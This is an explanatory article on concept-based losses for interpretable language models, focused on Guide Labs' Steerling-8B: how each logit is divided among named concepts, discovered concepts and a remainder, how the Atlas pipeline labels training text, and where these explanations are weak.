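# Concept-based losses: training models whose outputs are explained by named concepts

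## What it means to explain an output by named concepts

Concept-based losses are terms that developers add to a neural network's training objective so that people can trace its outputs to concepts with ordinary names, such as "investing" or "formal tone". Researchers first applied the idea to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later to models that generate text.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put all their savings into one company's stock, and the reply contains the word "diversify". An explanation by named concepts lists how much of the model's tendency to produce that word came from "investing", how much from "financial risk", how much from concepts the model formed without anyone naming them, and how much from a remainder that belongs to no concept.

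### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the body of the network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of two models that *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines, each hidden state holds 3,584 numbers. None of these numbers has a name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such lists as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader.

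The last step before the output is simple by comparison. The output head stores one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, a raw score. In symbols, with *h* for the hidden state and *W*(y) for the row belonging to token *y*:

logit(y) = h · W(y)

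In a small example, the hidden state is three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the vocabulary is three words. If the row for "diversify" is (2, 1, 3), its logit is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×3 = 5. Rows of (1, 1, −1) for "wait" and (−1, 0, 2) for "banana" give logits of 3 and −2. The model then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives "diversify" a probability of 88%, "wait" 12% and "banana" less than 0.1%. Explanations by concept use logits rather than probabilities because, if the hidden state is a sum of parts, every logit is a sum of matching parts.

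The weights come from training, which changes the model's parameters in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The usual loss for text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that appears in the training text. In the toy case, if that token was "diversify", the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it was "wait", the loss is about 2.1, and the next step shifts the parameters to make "wait" more likely in that context.

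Nothing in this number depends on whether a person can make sense of the hidden state. Any arrangement of the numbers that predicts equally well has the same loss. Developers who want a readable arrangement therefore have to put it into the objective, and the general form is a weighted sum:

L = L(task) + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L(task) is the loss for the task itself, here predicting tokens. The other terms are interpretability losses, each of which grows when the model lacks a property that an explanation needs. The weights λ set how much each of these counts relative to prediction, and setting them all to zero leaves only the task loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the start-up Guide Labs, adds three interpretability losses to the task loss. The first falls when a named concept switches on in passages that carry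 its label. The second trains the discovered concepts to account for what the named ones do not. The third penalises overlap between the two groups. Minimising the sum involves compromise, since a step that improves one term can worsen another.

### A concept as a pair

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a concept as a pair, c = (z, m). The variable *z* is a quantity that the model uses to compute the logit, and someone can alter it to change the output. The description *m* is for human readers and consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words.

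For "investing", the description might have the label "Investing", the sentence "putting money into assets in the hope of a return", and the words "stock", "portfolio" and "dividend". The variable has two parts in the models discussed here. One is an activation, a number between 0 and 1 that is high where the model detects investing; say it is 0.9 at the position where "diversify" will go. The other is an embedding, a learned list of numbers as long as the hidden state, which the model scales by the activation and adds in. Multiplying that scaled embedding by the row for "diversify" gives the contribution of "investing" to the word. The toy logit of 5 might then break down as 2.6 from "investing", 1.1 from "financial risk", 0.9 from discovered concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. (Contributions can also be negative, when a concept counts against a word.)

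The examples of concepts in the Guide Labs report range from broad ones like "politics" to narrow ones like "ranked-choice ballot counting", and they include features of style or approach, such as sarcasm or step-by-step reasoning. For each one, someone who knows the field could tell, given enough context, whether it is present in a piece of text. A discovered concept meets only half of the definition at first, because it has a variable but no description. People may or may not manage to write one afterwards.

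For named concepts, the order is reversed. Guide Labs produced the descriptions before it had a model, and training then attached a variable to each one. A description may therefore be wrong, or only partly right, about what its variable represents in the trained model. For example, the variable labeled "investing" might also represent that the person asking sounds wealthy. The figure of 2.6 would still correctly measure the variable's effect on the logit, but "investing" would describe only part of what the variable represents.

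The list of contributions also covers only the last part of the network. It can show that "investing" raised the logit of "diversify" by 2.6, but the many layers that turned the user's question into an activation of 0.9 are as hard to interpret as in any other model. Guide Labs accepts this limit. Its claim covers specified kinds of attribution, not every neuron or attention head.

### The concept bottleneck model

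The design that these models descend from is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues summarise it, the model has two stages. A function φ maps the input *x* to a list of concept activations *c*, and a function ψ computes the answer *y* from *c*:

x → c → y

A bank might want a program to decide which customer messages need a risk warning. For a message about putting all one's savings into a single stock, φ returns 0.9 for "investing", 0.2 for "retirement" and 0 for "sarcasm". The second stage, ψ, receives only these three numbers. If ψ is a weighted sum with weights 3, 1 and 0, the score is 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9, which anyone can check by hand. A clerk who sees that one of these numbers is wrong can overwrite it and get a corrected score.

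Training such a model takes two losses, each with its own set of correct answers. The concept loss compares φ(x) with the message's concept labels, here 1 for "investing" and 0 for the others. The prediction loss compares the final output with the right decision. Developers can train the two stages together or separately, and this choice affects what information the activations carry. Either way, someone has to supply the concept labels. This is manageable for three concepts and a few thousand messages, but it is much more work for the training text of a language model.

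Labelling is only part of the difficulty with language. The bank's program makes one decision per message, whereas a language model repeatedly picks one token from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Knowing that a passage is about investing and has a cautious tone narrows the choice a good deal, but it does not determine whether the next word is "diversify" or "spread", supply the name of the company that the user mentioned, or close a bracket. A model limited to a fixed list of topics would either write badly or learn to encode the missing information in its topic activations, whose names would then no longer be accurate.

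Ismail and colleagues (2024), in work on generative models that Madsen and colleagues build on, added a second channel of unlabeled concepts to capture what the named ones miss. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; revised March 2026), an essay by the head of Guide Labs, gives some examples of concepts that the company's model formed unprompted, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Few people would think to put these on a list of topics, but a model needs concepts like them to produce the right token. With the second channel, part of each output depends on variables that had no human meaning when training began, so the simple guarantee of the bank's program, that the answer depends on the named concepts alone, no longer holds.

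### Explaining a finished model, or training one to be explained

Most research on the inner workings of language models starts from a model that has already been trained. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to the model's hidden states. If it can tell from them whether a passage concerns investing, the hidden states contain that information. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each hidden state from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the passages where it is active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in prose and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that prose, and used the pair in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. These methods leave the model unchanged and can be tried on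 any model whose hidden states are available. Building the explanation into training requires labelled text and a new training run, but it places the named variables on the path to the output from the start. Guide Labs argues that methods applied after training recover what is present in a hidden state without establishing that the model uses it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, grants that linear probes work well but warns against assuming that directions in a network's hidden states correspond to concepts. This warning bears on both approaches.

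### Steerling-8B

The main example of a language model with concept-based losses is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Guide Labs announced a concept model of this size in December 2025 and released the weights on 23 February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). The software package for running it, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, lists 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones. *Interpretability without actionability* mistakenly describes the named concepts as medical, but they cover many fields, including medicine, law, philosophy and technology.

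Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion language model. In training, a random share of the tokens in a passage are replaced with a mask marker, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, finishing one block before it starts the next. Each block begins as a row of masks, which the model fills in over repeated passes, starting with the positions where it is most confident instead of going strictly from left to right. The loss is still the negative logarithm described above, averaged over the masked positions.

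Guide Labs chose diffusion because an idea such as "investing" usually spreads over a phrase, and its *Causal Diffusion Language Models* presents updating several tokens together as an advantage for steering and interpretability. Concept-based losses do not require diffusion, however. Madsen and colleagues also trained ordinary left-to-right models with the same concept module, which sits between the body of the network and the output head. In Steerling-8B, the module accounts for 4% of the parameters.

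Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens, and a further stage added 150 billion from a mixture with more code and mathematics, for the total of 1.35 trillion given in the release announcement. The released weights are for a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented a later, instruction-following version on 3 June 2026 as the model behind Clarity, an invitation-only chat service. Clarity shows a panel of concepts beside each answer. When Plant and Guo asked about African fauna, wildlife was prominent in the panel, and clicking on a chunk of the answer showed the concepts for that chunk alone. The August 2026 version of the technical report describes how Guide Labs trained the instruction-following model. By late November 2026, Guide Labs had announced no successor on its blog. The newest post, dated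 29 October, was about inference, the running of trained models.

A program that never looked inside the model could produce a plausible topic label from the text alone. If a panel like Clarity's listed "investing" beside the advice to diversify, a reader would probably find it convincing because the advice is about investing. To judge the explanation, the reader also needs to know how the losses tie a variable inside the network to the word "investing" and keep other information out of it. The reader needs to know how much of the preference for "diversify" the concepts account for, and how much falls to the remainder. Finally, the explanation has to be true of the model, so that turning "investing" down would change the answer as expected from the numbers.

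## How an output is divided among named concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder

For each position in the text, the body of Steerling-8B's network passes a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers to the concept module. The module rewrites *h* as a sum of three lists of the same length: one from the named concepts, one from the discovered concepts and one for the remainder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report, gives the formulas, which use only multiplication, addition and one standard function.

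### From a hidden state to contributions

Two small networks, called heads, take *h* as their input. One of them, *f*, computes a score for each of the 33,732 named concepts. The other, *g*, does the same for the 101,196 discovered concepts. A score can be any number, so the module applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into an activation between 0 and 1:

k = σ(f(h)),  u = σ(g(h))

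A score of 2.2 becomes an activation of 0.9, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −4 becomes about 0.02. Unlike token probabilities, concept activations do not have to sum to 1, so a single position can have activations near 1 for "investing", for a cautious tone and for addressing the reader as "you".

Every concept also has an embedding, written K₁, K₂ and so on for the named concepts and U₁, U₂ and so on for the discovered ones. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results within each group:

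k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

Whatever these two sums fail to reproduce is the remainder, ε:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output head receives all three parts added together, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε. Since a logit is h̄ multiplied by the token's row of weights, it splits into matching parts:

logit(y) = k̂ · W(y) + û · W(y) + ε · W(y)

The first two terms are themselves sums over concepts, so they split further. The contribution of named concept *i* to token *y* is

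kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W(y))

Only the activation in this product depends on the text. The other factor, Kᵢ · W(y), is fixed after training, and anyone who has the weights can compute it for all 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary to see which ones the concept favours. Guide Labs uses this method to look for names for the discovered concepts. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes multiplying a concept's embedding by the token weights and inspecting the tokens with the highest results.

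A concept therefore favours the same tokens in every context, and the context can change only how strongly. If "investing" favours "diversify" over "gamble", it does so in both a sober reply and a joke about casinos. If the next word in the joke should be "gamble", other concepts or the remainder have to make that word more likely.

The split is exact, apart from rounding, because the network's last normalisation comes before the module and the output head adds no constant of its own. Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If it came between the sum and the head, the size of each contribution would depend on all the others. Contributions to a probability do depend on one another, because probabilities are computed from exponentials of logits, so the 88% for "diversify" in the earlier example does not divide into a fixed number of percentage points per concept.

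A large contribution may also have no effect on which token the model produces. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the logit of every token, including "diversify". It would rank high in the list for "diversify", but the probabilities would not change, because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels when each is divided by the total. Explaining why the model produced "diversify" rather than "wait" requires comparing the concept's contributions to both tokens. The attribution formulas in the technical report cover only the token that the model produced.

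### How many concepts take part

For each named concept, the module stores two lists of 4,096 numbers. The head *f* uses one to compute the score, and the other is the embedding that goes into the sum. Separate parameters therefore determine when a concept is active and what it does when active, and training has to make both fit the same name. With 33,732 concepts, the lists form two tables of about 138 million numbers each.

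A full table of embeddings for the discovered concepts would hold 101,196 × 4,096 numbers, or about 415 million. To save memory and computation, Guide Labs builds it as the product of two smaller tables, *U* = *AB*. Table *A* has 256 coefficients for each discovered concept. Table *B* has 256 lists of 4,096 numbers, which all the discovered concepts share. The module computes a concept's embedding by multiplying each shared list by the matching coefficient and adding the results. The two tables together hold 256 × (101,196 + 4,096) numbers, or about 27 million, roughly a fifteenth as many as the full table.

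Factorising the table restricts what the discovered concepts can represent. Each of them is a mixture of the same 256 lists, so û is too, whichever concepts are active. Any part of the hidden state that these lists cannot reproduce has to come from the named concepts or end up in the remainder. In Guide Labs' trial runs with models of around one billion parameters, factorising the table lowered the concepts' share of total logit magnitude from about 0.90 to about 0.80 but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The company judged the smaller table worth this reduction. In another trial, raising the number of discovered concepts from three times to five times the number of named ones produced no measured gain, so Steerling-8B keeps the ratio at exactly three.

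There is also the question of how many concepts count at any one position. A sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so without a limit each of the 134,928 concepts would contribute a little to every logit. Nobody could make use of such a list. In the stage of training after pretraining, Guide Labs restricted the sums at each position to the top 32 named and the top 128 discovered concepts. A logit then has at most 160 concept terms, plus the remainder. (For pretraining itself, the configuration tables in the technical report disagree: one gives a limit of 16 named concepts, the other no limit.)

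This restriction shortens the explanation without removing anything from the output. The module computes the remainder ε by subtraction, so ε includes whatever the omitted concepts would have added to k̂ and û. If a thousand omitted concepts would each have added 0.001 to a logit, the remainder's contribution to that logit rises by 1.

### Adding up over a passage

Someone who asks why a model gave a piece of advice usually wants an answer for a whole passage. Guide Labs therefore adds up each concept's contributions over a chunk, a short stretch of text that the model ends with a special marker:

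Γᵢ = Σₜ kᵢ,ₜ × (Kᵢ · W(yₜ))

Here kᵢ,ₜ is the activation of concept *i* at position *t*, yₜ is the token the model produced there, and Σₜ is the sum over all positions in the chunk. For example, in a chunk of three tokens, "spread", "your" and "risk", suppose the activations of "investing" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the fixed factors for the tokens are 2, −0.5 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its factor gives contributions of 1.8, −0.1 and 0.7, so the total for "investing" is 2.4. The sums for discovered concepts and for the remainder work the same way.

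The technical report shows the result for a real answer to the question about putting all one's savings into one stock. For one chunk of the answer, the leading concepts were these:

| Contribution to the chunk | Concept |
|---|---|
| 0.017 | Risk and Danger |
| 0.011 | Investing and Capital Markets |
| 0.0094 | Retail Speculative Trading |
| 0.0085 | Small Number Representations |
| 0.0064 | Second-Person Address |

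The last two have nothing to do with finance, but they suit an answer written as a numbered list that addresses the user as "you". The figures look too small to be sums of raw logits and are probably shares of a total, since Guide Labs' public software normalises contributions when it attributes chunks to concepts. If so, the five leading concepts together account for about 5% of that total, and most of the explanation is spread across many small terms that a short list leaves out.

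Totals for a chunk can also hide a concept's effect on individual tokens. A concept that strongly favours one token and strongly opposes the next may have a total near zero, although it mattered at both positions. Unless normalised, totals also tend to grow with the length of the chunk, which makes long and short chunks hard to compare.

These sums don't show why "investing" had an activation of 0.9. To trace the activation back to the prompt, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) uses Integrated Gradients, an existing method for tracing a number inside a network back to the input. The method starts from a prompt in which the mask marker replaces a token, moves in small steps towards the actual token, and records how sensitive the activation is at each step. The token's score is the average sensitivity multiplied by the distance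 between mask and token. One can then trace a word in the prompt to a concept, and that concept to a word in the answer. The link from concept to answer is exact arithmetic, but the link from prompt to concept is an estimate that runs through all 32 layers of the network.

### Why the sum is always exact

Guide Labs stresses that its method divides a logit without approximation. This guarantees little, as an example with a hidden state of only two numbers shows.

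Let *h* be (3, 1) and the token's weights be (1, 1), so that the logit is 4. The named concept "investing" has an activation of 0.9 and the embedding (2, 0), which gives k̂ = (1.8, 0). A discovered concept has an activation of 0.5 and the embedding (0, 1), which gives û = (0, 0.5). Subtracting both from *h* leaves ε = (1.2, 0.5). The dot products of k̂, û and ε with the token's weights give their contributions to the logit, which are 1.8, 0.5 and 1.7.

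If the embedding of "investing" were instead (−2, 0), which points in the opposite direction, the named part would be (−1.8, 0) and the remainder would be (4.8, 0.5).

| Part | Contribution with embedding (2, 0) | Contribution with embedding (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Logit | 4 | 4 |

In the first division, "investing" is the largest single reason for the token, but in the second it counts against the token. Both divisions are exact, and the model's output is the same in both.

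The general proof takes one line. Put the definition of the remainder into the sum that the output head receives:

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The concept sums cancel whatever their values, so embeddings filled with random numbers would pass the test as well as carefully trained ones. The technical report also gives this identity, in an appendix on whether to keep the remainder. Because the concept sums cancel, the module has no effect on what the finished model writes unless someone intervenes on a concept. Removing the module and passing *h* straight to the output head would give the same logits.

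This weakens another of the report's claims, that the architecture forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation. The concepts are on the path to the output, but so is the remainder, which makes up for any error in them. Because of the identity, lowering an activation changes the output only if the software keeps the old remainder instead of recomputing it.

Guide Labs researchers recognise part of the problem, writing that the division is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the remainder carries most of the prediction. But a small remainder is not enough to make the division informative. Suppose that in the example "investing" supplied (3, 0) and the discovered concept supplied (0, 1), leaving a remainder of zero. Changing the label "investing" to "sarcasm" would leave every number the same, because the calculation does not use the labels.

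So the quality of an explanation depends on training rather than on the formula. The losses have to give the concepts a meaningful share of the prediction and tie each one to its name. During training, Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder so that the model cannot rely on it, which means the output head does not always receive *h*.

### What the released software computes

The public software follows the formulas that include the remainder. According to Guide Labs' documentation, it splits the hidden state into a named part, a discovered part and a remainder, then passes their sum to the output head. The remainder's definition doesn't limit its size, although the documentation calls it a "small correction term". In the right-hand column of the example, the remainder is larger than the logit.

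At each position, the software can return the three parts along with the strongest named concepts and their scores. To save memory, it does not normally store the activations of the other concepts, and users cannot request the full list for a group as large as the discovered concepts. One of its three example notebooks generates text, and another splits each token's logit into the three parts. The third ranks only the named concepts for a whole chunk, so it does not show how large the remainder was.

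### Other ways to combine the parts

A remainder that comes from subtraction is only one option. In the December 2025 article, Ismail and colleagues described a stricter design, in which the output head receives the two concept sums and nothing else:

h̄ = k̂ + û

In the example, the head would receive (1.8, 0.5) instead of (3, 1), and the logit would be 2.3. With the reversed embedding, it would be −1.3. A bad embedding now changes the model's predictions, so the ordinary text-prediction loss discourages it. The contributions again add up exactly to the logit, which is more meaningful here because the output has no other source. The named concepts may still matter little, since the discovered ones outnumber them and could account for nearly all of the output.

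Guide Labs kept the remainder in Steerling-8B because a small model without it predicted text markedly worse. Guide Labs' later posts and documentation still refer readers to the December article for the architecture, but that article's formula omits the remainder. If the formula is applied to the released model, the contributions will generally not add up to the model's logits.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, place the parts side by side instead of adding them up. They start from a pretrained model, such as Llama 3 8B, and put two layers after its body. One has a unit for each named concept, which for a set of news articles meant just four: world, sport, business and technology. The other has units without labels. The output head takes the two lists of numbers joined end to end, and the logit is a weighted sum of all of them:

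logit(y) = a₁V₁(y) + a₂V₂(y) + … + s₁Z₁(y) + s₂Z₂(y) + …

The *a* terms are the activations of the named concepts, the *s* terms are the values of the unlabelled units, and *V* and *Z* are their weights for token *y*. In this design, each named concept has a separately trainable weight for each token instead of an embedding. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, a concept's effect on a token depends on the token's row in the output head, so tokens with similar rows receive similar contributions. Sun and colleagues also penalise the named concepts' weights in a way that favours zeros, which helps limit the number of tokens each concept affects.

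The unlabelled layer does not automatically correct errors, because it computes its values from the hidden state without first subtracting the concepts' contributions. If "investing" contributed 1.8 to a logit of 4 and the unlabelled units contributed 2.2, reversing the sign of the concept's weight would lower the logit to 0.4. But Sun and colleagues warn that, after training, the output head may rely so heavily on the unlabelled layer that the concept activations become irrelevant to the choice of token. The contributions would still add up exactly to the logit. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this reliance with another training objective that removes information about the concepts from the unlabelled layer.

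They trace this hybrid structure to work on images, including the post-hoc concept bottleneck models of Yüksekgönül, Wang and Zou (2023). In the hybrid version of those models, developers first fit a predictor that uses only the concepts. They then freeze it and fit a second predictor on the network's internal features to correct the remaining errors. If the first predictor gives a score of 2.3 and the correct score is 4, the second learns to add about 1.7.

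These are the same figures as in the left-hand column of the example, but the order of training gives them a clearer meaning. The 2.3 is the score from a predictor trained to do as well as it could with the concepts alone. The second predictor can still outweigh that score. If the concepts had scored −1.3, it could have learned to add 5.3. Guide Labs instead trains the body of Steerling-8B and its concept module together, with no requirement that the concepts predict well alone. How much of a logit goes to "investing" and how much to the remainder therefore depends on the losses and their weights.

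## Choosing the concepts and labelling the training text

Computing an explanation does not involve the concepts' names, so only the labels on the training text connect a name to a variable. Training raises the activation of the "investing" variable in passages labelled "investing". If those passages are actually about gambling, the variable will come to detect gambling, but the panel beside the answer will still show "Investing".

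Nobody could read and label 1.5 trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built Atlas, a pipeline in which language models do nearly all the work. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) first described it in *Atlas*, and Madsen and colleagues give a fuller account.

### From documents to names

Atlas starts from a sample of 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Guide Labs split these into 44 million chunks by joining whole sentences until each chunk reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Labels for whole documents would be too coarse, since a long article may have only one paragraph about investing.

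Mistral-Small-3.1, an open-weight language model with 24 billion parameters, then tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 free-form words or phrases. The prompt set headings for the tags according to the kind of text. For web pages, the headings covered topic, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about two suitors of the goddess Inanna received tags including "mesopotamian-mythology", "goddess-suitors" and "character-conflicts". Guide Labs chose this model mainly because it kept to the format. Microsoft's Phi models fell into repetitive loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often produced the wrong number of fields. A format error in 1% of chunks would spoil nearly half a million annotations.

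Mistral produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many meant almost the same thing, like "missing pet" and "missing dog". Guide Labs used a small model to turn each tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then grouped the lists with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. The number of clusters partly determines how specific the concepts are. Guide Labs tried values from 100 to 100,000 and had Mistral rate how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. The ratings levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, and the company chose 80,000.

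The same ratings determined which clusters were kept. On a ten-point scale, tags near the centre of a cluster had to score at least 9, randomly chosen tags at least 8, and tags at the edge at least 7. A group like "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which share little but their first letters, would fail this test, which removed 17,443 of the 80,000 clusters. For each of the remaining 62,557, Mistral received 50 to 100 tags and wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description.

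Guide Labs then merged near-duplicates. Another small model compared the labels and descriptions, an algorithm grouped the most similar ones, and a language model wrote a new label for each group. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become one concept. After two or three rounds, about 33,606 concepts remained. The other 126 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts come from fixed lists of tones, demographic references and categories relevant to AI alignment.

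When clusters are merged, the wording of a name can affect training, because two different clusters with similar descriptions can end up sharing one label. This is less of a risk in research on finished models. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also uses a Mistral model to name clusters, but it treats the names as "hypotheses for inspection" and doesn't use them to find the clusters, so a bad name can mislead a reader without changing the cluster.

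The mix of topics in the library also reflects the mix in the sample. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social science for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. The mathematical fields of analysis, geometry and algebra together have over 3,700 concepts.

### Labels that only say yes

The full training corpus has about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as Mistral tagged. To label them, Guide Labs trained a much smaller annotator, built on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its training labels come from Mistral's tags. For example, if Mistral tagged a chunk "missing dog", and that tag belongs to a cluster that became a concept about lost pets, the chunk counts as an example of that concept. Guide Labs trained the annotator on 2.3 million chunks, selected to include more examples of rare concepts. The annotator condenses a chunk into 1,024 numbers and compares them with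 a stored list of numbers for each content concept, which gives each concept a score. It then assigns the concepts whose scores pass a threshold, up to a maximum number.

These training labels are positive-only, meaning that Mistral listed the concepts it found in a chunk but not the ones that were absent. A passage about retirement savings might receive "pensions" and "tax planning" but not "investing", although most readers would say it concerns investing. A missing label could mean that the concept is absent or that Mistral left it out.

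Ordinary binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, would count the retirement passage as a counterexample and teach the annotator to give "investing" a low score there. Ignoring all missing labels fails too, since the annotator could then reach a perfect loss by assigning every concept to every chunk. Guide Labs combines two terms. One is cross-entropy on the known labels only. The other is a non-negative positive-unlabelled loss, which estimates how badly the annotator does on true negatives without knowing which chunks they are. In its usual form, the estimate is

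max(0, N(unlabelled) − π × N(positive))

N(unlabelled) is the average penalty if every unlabelled chunk counts as a negative. N(positive) is the same penalty computed on chunks known to contain the concept, and π is the share of unlabelled chunks that contain it. If N(unlabelled) is 0.5, N(positive) is 3 and π is 0.1, the positives hidden among the unlabelled chunks account for about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of the penalty, which leaves 0.2 for the true negatives. The maximum with zero stops a flexible model from pushing this estimate below zero by memorising its examples. Someone has to estimate π for each concept, and too high a value makes the annotator assign the concept too often.

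Monson and colleagues also mention the option of adding a few synthetic negatives to each example. The language model's own training handles missing labels less carefully. Ismail and colleagues describe these labels as "unknown" rather than negative, but the concept loss used to train Steerling-8B counts each one as a 0.

### How accurate the labels are

To check each stage, Guide Labs had a language model judge rate how strongly a tag or concept was present in its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted a rating of 2 or more as a success.

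| What the judge rated | Mean score | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's tags | 3.62 | 97.5% of tags |
| Concepts inherited from those tags | 3.50 | 98.0% of concept assignments |
| The annotator's labels on new chunks | 2.94 | 95.5% of chunks, by average score |

The last row matters most because the annotator labelled Steerling-8B's training text. In the judge's instructions, 3 means moderately present and 2 means "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". A film review that mentions shares once could pass as an example of investing. Guide Labs set the threshold low to catch minor themes, but the finished label records only that a concept is present, so a passing mention counts as much in training as a central topic. The 95.5% also comes from a lenient test, because a chunk passes on its average score. A chunk whose three labels score 4, 1 and 1 averages 2 and passes, although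 the judge found two of its labels absent.

The 2025 article reported better results, with about 97% success and most scores between 3.5 and 4.3, but these were for the 2.3 million chunks the annotator had trained on. The 2.94 comes from 597,000 chunks kept out of training, which are a better guide to the other 11 billion.

The judge rated only the labels the annotator assigned, so an annotator that gave each chunk its single most obvious concept might score close to 5 and still miss most of the concepts present. This is a serious gap because Steerling-8B's concept loss treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent. Madsen and colleagues reasonably argue that standard measures of precision are misleading here because the tags are incomplete. But people could label a few thousand chunks in full for a limited set of concepts and count what the annotator missed.

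The judge is also Mistral-Small-3.1, the model that wrote the tags, filtered the clusters and named them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect on subjective questions. People who rated tags and inherited concepts on samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which is some evidence that the judge was not generous in this case. Madsen and colleagues report only the judge's scores for the annotator's labels.

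Monson (2026), in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, released a related set of labels that outsiders can inspect. It covers 95 million chunks of educational web text, labelled by an improved pipeline with its own library of 16,790 concepts. Each chunk has 14.7 labels on average, and nearly half of the labels are about tone. "Matter-of-fact" is on 84% of the chunks. Even if those labels are correct, a concept that applies almost everywhere does little to explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. Monson adds that Guide Labs has no robust measure of how much its final clean-up of the concepts improved their quality.

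Language models can label text well when the question is narrow. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a model agreed with people's majority verdict on 98% of examples for ambition and 93% for envy, after the researchers had set aside unclear cases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with two of the researchers on 150 papers and found agreement of 0.81 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower when the question was looser. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) labelled emotions in short texts without formal definitions, and reports 70–80% agreement between people and a model, even though the people could see the model's labels while judging. The labelling task in Atlas is harder than any of these, with over 33,000 possible answers, and Atlas uses a much smaller model for it.

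In images, the accuracy of a model's labels can vary widely between datasets. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, with reference labels. On photographs of birds, 97% of the labels from the best model, Grounding DINO, were correct, and it found 90% of the labels it should have. On computer-drawn shapes, only 18% of its labels were correct. The models tested were small and already dated, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

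Their second finding, that a model can predict well even when its concepts are bad, is more worrying for Atlas. On photographs of celebrities, a concept bottleneck model trained with machine supervision predicted gender slightly better than one trained on human labels, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.99 and 0.95. But its concepts matched the human labels much less well, scoring 0.41 against 0.75 on another scale with a maximum of 1.

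Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately flipped each concept label in a set of bird photographs with a probability of 20%. The trained model's concept predictions were still 91.6% correct, down from 96.5%, but its accuracy in naming the species fell from 74.3% to 50.4%. The loss in concept accuracy was concentrated in the roughly a quarter of concepts most sensitive to noise, where accuracy was 66%, compared with 99% on the rest.

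An annotator's mistakes are unlikely to be this random. If the annotator regularly overlooks investing in passages about pensions, the language model can learn that omission as part of what "investing" means. Poor labels would also be harder to notice in Steerling-8B than in the bird classifier. Steerling-8B's remainder makes up for whatever the concepts get wrong, so the model could write equally good text with poor labels.

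### Whether people recognise the names

Guide Labs also tested the names on people, since a language model can write a plausible name for a meaningless cluster. The study used "lifted" words, which are unusually common in the chunks assigned to a concept:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Here P(w) is how often word *w* appears in all chunks, and P(w | c) is how often it appears in chunks with concept *c*. If "dividend" makes up 1 word in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100 in chunks labelled "investing", its lift is 100.

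In the first phase, nine people received word lists for 100 concepts from across the library. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% were a 3, and 17% were a 1 or 2. People rating the same list were unanimous about its coherence for only 53% of the concepts.

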